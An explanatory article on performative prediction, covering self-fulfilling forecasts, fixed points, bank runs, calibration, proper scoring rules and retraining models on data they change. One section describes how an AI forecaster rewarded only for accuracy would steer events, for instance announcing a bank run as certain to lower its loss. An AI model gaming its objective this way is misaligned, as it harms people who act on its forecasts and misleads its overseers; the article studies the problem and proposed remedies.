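# Predictions that depend on the predictor's own beliefs

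## How a belief can affect its own truth

Some predictions change the probability of the event they predict. A rumour that a bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can cause the bank to fail. When a traffic service shows that a road is clear, drivers switch to that road and congest it. An accurate belief about such an event has to account for the effects of holding that belief. There may be several beliefs that would each prove accurate, or none.

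The sociologist Merton (1948) named the best-known form of this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Later scholars rediscovered it and gave it other names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists "bootstrapped induction" and the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among them. Machine learning researchers use the term "performativity", which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) apply in *Performative Prediction* to any causal influence of a prediction on its target.

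### An eclipse and a bank run

On 12 August 2026 the Moon's shadow crossed Greenland, western Iceland and northern Spain. Espenak had listed the shadow's position every two minutes in *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12*, a NASA table dated February 2014. He warned that mountains and valleys on the Moon's edge might shift the limits of the track by about 1 to 3 kilometres. The table placed the shadow over western Iceland at 17:46 and 17:48 Universal Time. Darkness reached Keflavik, in south-west Iceland, at 17:47, according to Gulf News' *'Another world'*.

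The forecast of the 2026 solar eclipse changed people's travel plans, but their travel had no effect on the eclipse. One hotel in western Iceland took its first booking for the day 14 years ahead, and millions of people crowded into Spanish towns to watch, as ABC News' *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026) reported.

Merton drew the same contrast using Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict about its return, and a parable about a bank. The Last National Bank of 1932 is solvent and well run. A rumour spreads that it is not, enough depositors believe the rumour, and within two days their queues have ruined a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. Banks are vulnerable to this because they promise depositors their money on demand but lend most of it out for longer, so they cannot pay everyone at once. The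 economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled this mathematically in 1983, and in their model the same bank can end up either calm or in a run. The existence of more than one such outcome is the theme of Dybvig's Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022).

### Credence, response function, fixed point

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.3 in a bank run thinks a run is somewhat less likely than not. Some philosophers hold that a rational person may sometimes have an imprecise credence, which is represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A depositor whose functions give a run every probability from 0.2 to 0.6 thinks a run is neither very unlikely nor very likely, and has no more precise opinion.

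The response function *f* takes a credence or forecast *p* and gives *f*(*p*), the event's probability when someone holds or publishes *p*. For the eclipse the function is flat, because the chance of darkness at Keflavik was close to 1 whether people put it at 0, 0.5 or 1. For the bank it slopes upward, because fear of a run makes a run more likely.

A fixed point is a value that the response function returns unchanged, so that *f*(*p*) = *p* and a belief or forecast with that value is correct once held or published. Reaber, in the philosophy paper *Rational Feedback*, uses an invented case to show why fixed points matter. You are certain that a mind reader will measure your credence in some claim and then set the chance of that claim to *f* of whatever she finds, and you know *f*. If your credence is 0.4 and *f*(0.4) is 0.7, you know that holding a credence of 0.4 makes 0.7 the correct one.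 Only a credence at a fixed point avoids this conflict. Fixed points also matter to readers of public forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that nobody can draw a useful conclusion from a forecast that may be far from the probability it produces.

The everyday term "self-fulfilling" is looser than this. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on markets where people bet on elections and other events, uses the word only for a forecast that changes behaviour in ways that make the forecast event more likely. This means the response function rises, but the forecast can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecast of 0.4 might raise the chance of an event from 0.1 to only 0.2. Merton's definition differs in requiring the initial belief to be false. The rumour about the Last National Bank was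 false when nobody believed it and became true once everybody did. A response function covers both cases because it gives the probability of failure at each level of belief.

### One fixed point, several, or none

On a graph of the resulting probability against credence, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. The number of fixed points depends on the curve's shape.

In the traffic example, suppose the chance of a jam is *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, where *p* is the published probability of a jam. If the forecast is 0.9, drivers avoid the road and the chance falls to 0.36, while a forecast of 0.1 draws more drivers and raises the chance to 0.84. Only a forecast of 0.5625 matches the chance it produces, so it is the single fixed point of *f*. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one fixed point whenever feedback is weak enough that changing the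 forecast always changes the outcome's probability by less than some constant fraction (below 1) of that change.

More than one prediction about a bank run can be correct, because the prediction can affect whether the run happens. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run. They choose 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 as the fixed points, where the published probability equals the probability that results from publishing it, so the newspaper could publish any of the three and be right.

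Suppose that Reaber's mind reader sets the chance at 0.9 if your credence is 0.5 or less, and at 0.1 if it is higher. There is then no fixed point, because every credence up to 0.5 is too low and every credence above 0.5 is too high. This depends on the jump at 0.5. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a response function without jumps always has at least one fixed point.

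### A worked curve

Suppose that one large depositor can sink a bank by withdrawing. With probability 0.1 she needs her money and withdraws whatever the forecast. With probability 0.1 she leaves it in whatever the forecast. Otherwise she withdraws if the published probability of a run exceeds some private threshold, and outsiders know only that her threshold is more likely to lie near the middle of the range than near 0 or 1. If the density of thresholds at *t* is 6*t*(1 − *t*), the chance that her threshold lies below *p* is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the response function is

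*f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

To find the fixed points, set *f*(*p*) = *p*. The resulting cubic has the root 0.5, and dividing it out leaves *p*² − *p* + 0.125 = 0, whose roots are about 0.146 and 0.854. Elsewhere the curve lies above or below the diagonal:

| Credence *p* | Resulting probability *f*(*p*) | Effect of adopting *f*(*p*) as the new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | rises |
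| 0.146 | 0.146 | stays |
| 0.3 | 0.273 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | stays |
| 0.7 | 0.727 | rises |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | stays |
| 1 | 0.900 | falls |

Suppose the town revises its belief repeatedly, each time adopting the probability that its last belief produced. If it starts at 0.4, it moves to 0.382, then 0.361, 0.337 and 0.311. It reaches 0.176 after ten rounds and continues towards 0.146. If it starts at 0.6, it moves up by the same steps towards 0.854. So the two outer fixed points attract nearby beliefs, and the middle one repels them.

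The slope of the curve explains the difference. It equals 4.8*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.6 at each outer fixed point and 1.2 at the middle one. Near 0.146, each round of revision cuts the gap to about three-fifths. Near 0.5, each round widens the gap by about a fifth, so a town at 0.49 drifts away slowly at first and then faster. A belief of exactly 0.5 would stay there, but any small rumour or reassurance would move it away. The newspaper's curve behaves the same way, with slopes of 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9.

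These movements depend on how people revise their beliefs. If people form one belief and never revise it, all three fixed points are equally accurate and nothing moves anyone towards the outer two.

The number of fixed points depends on the strength of the reaction as well as its shape. If the 0.8 is replaced by a general number *k*, with a chance of (1 − *k*)/2 that the depositor always withdraws and the same chance that she never does, there are three fixed points only when *k* is greater than 2/3. At *k* = 0.6, only the fixed point at 0.5 remains, and it now attracts beliefs instead of repelling them.

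### Learning the curve and choosing a point on it

A person who wonders whether a bank will fail may be uncertain both about the response function, which is how strongly depositors would react to each level of fear, and about which fixed point the town will end up at.

Data can, in principle, answer the question about the response function. An observer needs cases with different levels of belief, and evidence that the belief, rather than some underlying trouble, made the difference. Both are hard to get. Data from a town that has always been calm can show the curve near 0.146 but almost nothing about what would happen at 0.7. Where belief does vary, it tends to vary along with the facts. *Price as Focal Point* describes this difficulty for election markets, where donors and journalists respond to prices, polls and debates at once. To isolate the effect of the price, a researcher would need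 an event that moved the price without directly changing the candidates' real prospects.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) come close to such a test for banks in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*. They used language models to search historical newspapers and compiled 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. Among banks that suffered a run, 59% of those in the financially weakest tenth failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. The nearest real counterparts to Merton's rumour are 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of these, about six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. With so few cases the figure is rough, and the record omits rumours that started no run. Even so, the results suggest that belief alone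 rarely destroys a sound bank, and that Merton's parable describes an uncommon case.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is an example. Lang and Saphir (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Speed of US bank failures to play starring role*, that depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours and had another $100 billion queued for withdrawal. The Federal Reserve's review (2023) nonetheless called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", citing the bank's handling of interest-rate and liquidity risk. Fear made the run faster, but depositors were responding to real problems at the bank.

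Suppose researchers have measured the response function perfectly, and it is the worked curve. They still do not know whether to expect 0.146, 0.5 or 0.854, because all three are fixed points of the same curve. If the curve had only one fixed point, and the town's beliefs were known to settle at a fixed point, knowing the function would be enough to predict where they settle. With three, the researchers face a selection problem, the question of which fixed point or equilibrium to expect when there are several.

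Theorists sometimes choose between equilibria by argument. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) presents a model with two equilibria and selects one partly because it gives the forecaster a smaller loss and a smaller bias. Those are reasons to prefer that equilibrium, but by themselves they don't show that real forecasters have reached it.

Other evidence can help someone choose between fixed points. For example, anyone who knows that the town's belief started at 0.4 and that people revise it as described above can predict 0.146. Past experience can also help. Reaber argues that someone who has faced many cases with several fixed points, and has always ended up at the one closest to 0.5, would be irrational to expect anything much different next time. He thinks rationality alone probably provides no informative rule for picking a fixed point, although he calls his own arguments for this weak.

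A sharp guess over the fixed points is sometimes possible. Suppose that 18 of 20 similar towns settled at 0.146 and the other two at 0.854. An outsider could reasonably give the low point credence 0.9 and the high point 0.1, which makes the overall chance of a run about 0.217. This is a precise and good estimate as long as the outsider keeps it private, but it is not a fixed point. If the newspaper printed it and depositors responded along the worked curve, the chance of a run would become 0.197, and further rounds of printing and revising would bring it down to 0.146. The existence of several fixed points therefore does not by itself justify an imprecise credence. Someone who favours one has to show that, in the case at hand, starting beliefs, past cases and the way people revise their beliefs do not settle which fixed point to expect. That would be easier to show for a new kind of bank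 in a town with no record than for a twenty-first similar town.

### Three links between belief and outcome

In a bank run, depositors' belief that the bank will fail causes it to fail, because they act on that belief by withdrawing their money. In the mind reader's case, the belief also causes the outcome, but the believer doesn't have to do anything.

A belief can also be linked to its own truth without any such causation, when someone predicts the belief and acts on the prediction. Reaber supposes that an utterly reliable predictor has already forecast your credence in a claim and set the claim's chance to match, using a rule *f* that you know. Your credence cannot change what the predictor did. Reaber still thinks, with some hesitation, that you should hold a fixed point. This view is appealing because if you notice that your credence is 0.4, you learn that the predictor has set the chance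 at *f*(0.4). He calls this Newcombian feedback after Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills two boxes according to a forecast of which ones you will take.

A belief can also affect its own truth when rivals try to predict each other, because each one's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Economists study such situations as games. A game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own.

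In the bank example, suppose two people have each deposited 100. If both wait, each receives 110. If both withdraw now, the bank has to sell its loans at a loss and each receives 60. If only one withdraws, that person gets 100 and the other gets 20. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others will do. A depositor who thinks the other will withdraw with probability *q* expects 110 − 90*q* from waiting and 100 − 40*q* from withdrawing, so waiting is the best response when *q* is below 0.2 and withdrawing is the best response when it is above.

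A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Leaving aside choices made at random, this game has two equilibria, one where both depositors wait and one where both withdraw. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that a forecast of everyone's behaviour is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true once announced, exactly when it describes a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switched alone would do worse. The result relies on an assumption about how players react to a forecast, and it requires that no player is ever indifferent between two actions. A public forecast that both depositors will wait can come true, and so can a forecast that both will withdraw. A forecast that one will wait while the other withdraws cannot, because the depositor who was forecast to wait would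 read it and withdraw too.

Each depositor's decision also depends on what the two know about each other. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a bank writes privately to each depositor to say that it is sound. Both may believe the letter but wonder whether the other received one, and a credence of just over 0.2 that the other will withdraw is enough to make withdrawing the better choice. If the bank instead tells them both in the same room, neither has to wonder whether the other was told.

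## Published forecasts and whether they can come true

People can act on a forecast once it is public. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, a forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that would change the outcome being forecast. Like Merton twenty years later, Morgenstern thought forecasts of natural events did not have this problem.

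Suppose wheat farmers plant according to the price they expect, *E*, and the harvest then sells for 90 − 0.5*E* a tonne, because a high expected price leads to a large harvest. Without a forecast they expect last year's price of 40, so the harvest will sell for 70. A forecaster who works this out and tells nobody will be right. If she publishes 70 and the farmers believe her, they plant more and the harvest sells for 55.

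### The 1954 theorem

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still be right. In the wheat market, a published price forecast of 60 comes true, because farmers who expect 60 grow a harvest that sells for 60. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which may win votes for the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or for the trailing one (an underdog effect).

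Both papers proved that a continuous response function, one without jumps, has at least one fixed point if the outcome lies in a bounded range. For a probability, the proof is short and starts with the function *g*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *p*, the amount by which the event's probability exceeds the forecast.

- At *p* = 0, *g* is zero or positive, because *f*(0) cannot be below 0.
- At *p* = 1, *g* is zero or negative, because *f*(1) cannot be above 1.
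- A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point *f*(*p*) = *p*.

When a forecast covers several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of three parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can be used in the same way to prove that some version of the forecast would come true. The proof holds however strongly the public reacts. Grunberg later restated the conclusion for self-defeating predictions in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), writing that in most cases at least one correct prediction exists, at least conceptually.

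Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find the correct public forecast, the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her. Suppose each wheat farmer gives equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price of 40. A forecast of 60 then leads them to expect 50, and the price is 65. The correct public forecast is now 64 instead of 60, and a forecaster who overestimates her credibility will miss it.

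The theorem also does not carry over to every economic model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an exchange economy under uncertainty and found that, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know how far people believe them, and lets people revise their expectations after each error. Some people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. The rest are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With a significant share of hermits, the system settles at one stable outcome, and a forecaster who can predict it privately can also predict it publicly. When nearly everyone is a tracker, the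 outcome follows expectations, so a fully believed public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible. The main obstacle to such a forecast is the forecaster's credibility.

### When the response jumps

Suppose a health agency runs a vaccination campaign whenever the published probability of an outbreak is at least 1/2. The campaign always prevents the outbreak, which would otherwise always happen. The response function is therefore 1 for forecasts below 1/2 and 0 for the rest. Like the mind reader's rule that jumped at 0.5, it has no fixed point, and here every forecast differs from the resulting probability by at least 1/2.

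Only a downward jump can leave the curve with no fixed point. The curve lies on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0 and on or below it at a forecast of 1, so it must either meet the diagonal or jump down over it. A response that jumps only upward, as when all depositors panic once the forecast passes 0.5, always has at least one fixed point.

Real responses always have jumps, because populations consist of whole people, but in an election the jumps hardly matter. If a million voters each have their own threshold for switching, the vote share changes by one millionth at a time, and some forecast will come true to within that margin. The agency's rule causes a serious problem because a single threshold decides the whole outcome.

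### Calibration and randomised forecasts

A forecaster who publishes many forecasts can aim for calibration, which is weaker than getting each probability right and requires only that events forecast at probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain its value with a traveller who hears the chance of rain in an unfamiliar city. If forecasts are calibrated everywhere, she can use the same rule in every city to decide whether to unpack her umbrella; otherwise, she must first learn how often it rains there after a 70% forecast.

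Any forecaster who settles on one number each season will fail this test against the agency. Outbreaks never follow forecasts of 1/2 or more and always follow lower ones, so in both groups the frequency of outbreaks differs from the forecasts by at least 1/2. Foster and Hart use the same rule for rain, with an imaginary "rain-maker" in place of the agency.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can still guarantee calibration, whatever the weather does, by choosing her forecasts at random. For example, she might announce 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The rain-maker may know these odds and all her past forecasts, but he must act before seeing the number she draws. Because he doesn't know which forecast to contradict, she can set the odds so that her expected record does not get noticeably worse, whatever he does.

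Classic randomised calibration can fail when a forecast is published, because people can read the forecast before they act. Foster and Hart call a method "leaky" if its forecasts stay calibrated even when others see each one before acting. Their alternative, continuous calibration, has this property because it groups nearby forecasts together before comparing them with what happened.

A forecaster facing the agency could toss a coin each season to decide whether to publish 0.49 or 0.51. An outbreak would follow every forecast of 0.49 and no forecast of 0.51, so each number is badly wrong when judged separately. But if the two are grouped, the forecasts average about 0.50 and outbreaks occur in about half the seasons, so the forecaster counts as calibrated. Foster and Hart argue that this grouping does little harm, because someone whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast will do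 much the same at 0.49 and 0.51. That is fair for many readers of forecasts, but not for the agency, which does opposite things at those two numbers.

### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Forecasts can be calibrated without any foresight. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that choose each forecast to offset earlier errors. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced the idea in 2005.

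The simplest version tries only to make the average forecast match the average outcome. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and keep a running total *S* of *y* − *p* over all past rounds. One more round changes the square of the total to

*S*² + 2(*y* − *p*)*S* + (*y* − *p*)².

The forecaster can keep the middle term from being positive. If *S* is positive, she forecasts 1, so *y* − *p* is zero or negative. Otherwise she forecasts 0, so *y* − *p* is zero or positive. The square of the total then grows by at most 1 each round, so after *T* rounds the total is at most √*T* in size, and the average forecast is within 1/√*T* of the average outcome. This holds even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast.

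Against the agency, the method forecasts 0 in the first season and an outbreak follows. The total is now 1, so the method forecasts 1 and no outbreak follows. The total returns to 0 and the cycle repeats. After any even number of seasons, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 1/2, although every forecast was as wrong as possible.

Stricter versions use a weighted total *S*(*p*), in which past errors count for more if they came from forecasts close to *p*. The forecaster looks for a *p* at which this total is zero, meaning that past errors around that value have cancelled out. If *S*(1) is zero or positive she forecasts 1, and if *S*(0) is zero or negative she forecasts 0. Otherwise the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If the weights vary continuously with *p*, the total must then be zero somewhere in between, and she can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval.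 The argument resembles the proof of the 1954 theorem, but the forecaster applies it to her own record of errors. She doesn't need to know how the public responds, and that response need not be continuous.

### A calibrated forecaster from samples

Schools and hospitals usually want a finished model, but the methods above produce an endless series of forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to turn such a series into a finished model. Each person has features *x*, such as age and smoking history. After the forecaster publishes a forecast *p*, the person's outcome *y*, a number from 0 to 1, may depend on *x* and *p* in any way. Earlier results on models that influence their own data required this dependence to be smooth, which excluded schools where counsellors give extra attention to students whose forecasts fall below a cutoff.

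The forecaster runs an error-correcting method for *n* rounds, with one person in each, and records what happens. Every round produces a rule for turning features into a forecast. The finished model keeps all *n* rules, and for each new person it picks one at random and publishes that rule's forecast.

Perdomo judges the model by a set *C* of tests. A test *c*(*x*, *p*) gives each case a weight between −1 and 1, and the model passes if the weighted average of *p* − *y* is close to zero. If the weight is 1 for everyone, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is the kind of agreement the 1954 papers considered. If it is 1 for smokers and 0 for others, the test makes the comparison among smokers. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every test in *C* satisfies

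|E[*c*(*x*, *p*)(*p* − *y*)]| ≤ Regret(*n*)/*n* + 4√((ln |*C*| + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*).

Here |*C*| is the number of tests, and Regret(*n*) is the largest total error the error-correcting method can build up on any of them in *n* rounds. The second term allows for an unlucky sample. For tests that vary continuously with *p*, Perdomo uses a method whose regret is at most √(*n*|*C*|). With ten tests and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 0.124 after 10,000 people and 0.012 after a million.

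The result answers much of Morgenstern's objection, since a forecaster can learn to be calibrated in this sense without knowing the response function. But it assumes that the response function stays the same and that forecasts do not change people's features or who turns up.

Perdomo also shows that such a guarantee can mean little. Suppose an event's chance is *p* + 0.01 when the forecast *p* is 0.5 or less, and *p* − 0.01 when it is higher, so there is no fixed point. A forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 0.5, which is 0.01 too low, or a number very slightly above 0.5, which is 0.01 too high. Any test that varies continuously with *p* gives the two forecasts nearly equal weight, so the errors cancel almost exactly on average. By choosing the two numbers close enough together, the forecaster can pass every such test to any accuracy.

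But the event then always has a chance of about 0.5, and the forecaster always publishes about 0.5. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcome, so her forecasts explain none of that variance. If she always published 0, the event would have a 0.01 chance of happening and her expected squared error would be 0.01. Always publishing 1 would give the same expected error.

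Perdomo describes this difference with two terms from machine learning. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. He proves that, for binary events, a model calibrated on suitable tests is performatively stable. The coin-tossing forecaster is stable because no other forecaster could do better on the data she produces, but she has the highest error of any forecaster in the example. Repeatedly retraining a model on data it has changed also leads to a stable model, if the process converges.

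Low error is not a sufficient goal either. If forecasts of whether students will graduate are self-fulfilling, always publishing 1 and always publishing 0 have the same low error, but nearly all the students graduate in the first case and nearly none in the second.

### What a forecaster paid for accuracy will publish

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts in such a way that a forecaster who cannot influence an event expects the best score from reporting her real credence. Squared error is an example. If she publishes *p* and the event's probability is *q*, her expected loss is

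(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part measures her inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which is largest at *q* = 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If she has no influence on the event, the second part is fixed and she can lower the loss only by being accurate. If *q* = *f*(*p*), she can also lower the loss by choosing a forecast that makes the event closer to certain or impossible.

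Suppose an event has probability *f*(*p*) = 0.5*p* + 0.2 when the published forecast is *p*. The only fixed point is 0.4. Substituting *f*(*p*) for *q* gives an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The honest forecast of 0.4 therefore has an expected loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 0 has the lowest possible, 0.20. A forecaster who minimizes expected loss will forecast 0, even though the event then has a probability of 0.2.

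Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide error reduction into learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the published forecast has been 0.4. Under the conditions that forecast created, switching to 0 would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40. But the switch also lowers the event's probability to 0.2, which cuts the loss by 0.20, to 0.20, so steering more than makes up for worse learning.

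The temptation depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. The response functions in the table are straight lines with different slopes. They all have a fixed point at 0.4, where the expected loss is always 0.24.

| Slope of *f* | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
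| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

At a slope of 0.2, the forecaster lowers her forecast slightly below the honest figure and gains almost nothing. At 0.4, she publishes half the honest figure. At 0.8, she publishes 0, which is closer to the truth again because her influence is strong enough to make the event rare.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for smooth response functions drawn at random, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts of complete certainty. With squared error, this is because a small change in the forecast at a fixed point has a negligible effect on the inaccuracy term but changes the uncertainty term at a rate of *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*), where *f*′ is the slope. That rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is exactly 0.5. At any other fixed point strictly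 between 0 and 1, the forecaster can improve the expected score by changing the forecast slightly. Where the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error equals the slope times its distance from 0.5.

The problem remains with more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The response functions were all linear, so these figures are a guide to how large the effect can be, not an estimate of real forecasters' errors.

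Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For an event that either happens or doesn't, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But any rule with this guarantee must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which is like paying an expert millions of dollars for forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents for forecasts near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can provide this guarantee.

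In their example of the newspaper and the bank run, publishing a forecast *p* makes the probability of a run *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Under squared error, the honest forecasts at the two outer fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9, each have an expected loss of 0.09, so the rule gives the newspaper's AI system no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from publishing 1, which raises the chance of a run to 0.946. A system trained only to minimise this loss, and able to work out its own influence, would announce that a run was certain.

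Oesterheld and colleagues prefer objectives that hold the outcome's probabilities fixed while the forecaster chooses her forecast, so she gets no credit for moving the event. Retraining does this, and prediction markets with many small traders come close. These methods lead towards fixed points, but the starting point determines which one they reach. Other researchers have proposed asking an AI system to forecast a hypothetical world in which nobody reads its forecast. This removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but the answer is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. In the wheat market, that answer is 70, which would be wrong once published.

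### Telling foresight from influence

A good record does not show whether a forecaster foresaw events or helped to cause them. Foster and Hart cite the record of FiveThirtyEight, an American site that forecast elections and sport. By June 2019 it had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart point out that this kind of match between forecasts and results, called calibration, is easy to achieve for yes-or-no events, so it is weak evidence of insight. Perdomo notes that outcomes influenced by a calibrated model look just as they would if the model had only predicted them very well.

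In medicine, a perfectly calibrated forecast can harm patients. Suppose a hospital gives an intensive treatment only to patients whose forecast chance of survival is at least 0.5. For one group of patients, the real chance is 0.7 with treatment and 0.3 without. The response function therefore jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at a forecast of 0.5, and both values are fixed points. A model that publishes 0.3 for this group is perfectly calibrated, because the patients go untreated and 30% of them survive. With treatment, 40 more out of every 100 would have survived. Squared error does not reveal the problem either, since the expected loss is 0.21 at both fixed points.

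As with the town that had always been calm, more data from the same hospital would only confirm the figure of 0.3. To learn the rest of the response function, the hospital would have to treat some of these patients, ideally chosen at random, despite the forecast.

Besco (2016) ran the equivalent experiment on election polls, varying the figures shown to a national sample of American citizens in a survey. Partisans were less likely to support a candidate shown far behind, and those who often talked about their vote with others were especially sensitive to the figures. Because the experimenter chose the figures, the candidates' real prospects cannot explain the difference. The result suggests that a poll showing a candidate far behind can be partly self-fulfilling. But the experiment measured survey answers, and the effect on actual votes could be smaller, especially for people who see many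 polls and already know roughly where the race stands.

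## Retraining a model on data it has changed

A bank that predicts defaults runs a model on every loan applicant and refits it to newer records every few months. If the bank charges more interest to applicants the model rates as risky, some of them will default because of the extra cost. The next version of the model, fitted to those defaults, will rate similar applicants as even riskier.

Most research on this loop now uses the framework that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They write *θ* for a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. The distribution map *D* takes *θ* and gives *D*(*θ*), the distribution of people's features and outcomes while that model is in use. It is like the response function, but for a whole population's data instead of one probability. In the basic framework the map never changes, so deploying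 the same model twice produces the same distribution. The framework therefore leaves out changes caused by recessions or by people remembering earlier models.

The risk of a model *θ*, Risk(*θ*, *D*), is its average loss on data from a distribution *D*. Its performative risk, Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), is its average loss on data from *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results from using the model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, while a stable model only has to fit the data it produces at least as well as any other model would fit that same data.

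Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, but the same example works for a school forecasting exam results. Suppose half the students have strong earlier grades and half have weak ones. The model forecasts a pass with probability 0.5 + *θ* for the strong students and 0.5 − *θ* for the weak ones. Teachers put more effort into students with high forecasts, so the real chances of passing are 0.6 + 0.25*θ* and 0.4 − 0.25*θ*.

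| Model | *θ* | Forecast for strong students | Their real chance | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model's forecasts are wrong by 0.05, but it has the lowest error because it makes the results easier to predict. Strong students pass slightly more often than under the stable model, and weak students slightly less often.

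The split between learning and steering can be written as an equation. If *φ* is the model now in use, the performative risk of a replacement *θ* is

Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))].

The term before the brackets (learning) falls when the school learns current conditions better, and the bracketed term (steering) falls when the new model steers students towards more predictable results. Switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the learning term by 0.0044 and lowers the steering term by 0.0067.

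The school can check from its own records whether its model is stable. It refits on data collected under the current model and sees whether the new model predicts that data better. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, checking whether the model is optimal is harder, because the records generally don't show how any other model would perform once deployed.

### When retraining settles

Retraining replaces each model with the one that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

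*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₜ)).

The stable models are the fixed points of this rule. In the school example, each refit sets the parameter to 0.1 plus a quarter of its previous value. Starting from 0, the parameter goes to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and approaches 0.133.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this whenever feedback is weak enough. Their condition uses three numbers.

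- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data move when the model changes. Changing the parameters by a distance *d* moves the data by at most *εd*. The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one into the other.
- The smoothness *β* limits how much a change in the data tilts the loss. Moving a data point by *d* changes the slope of the loss by at most *βd*.
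- The strong convexity *γ* is the least curvature of the loss. Plotted against the parameters, the loss is a bowl, and a larger *γ* means a more sharply curved one.

If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable model and retraining reaches it from any starting point.

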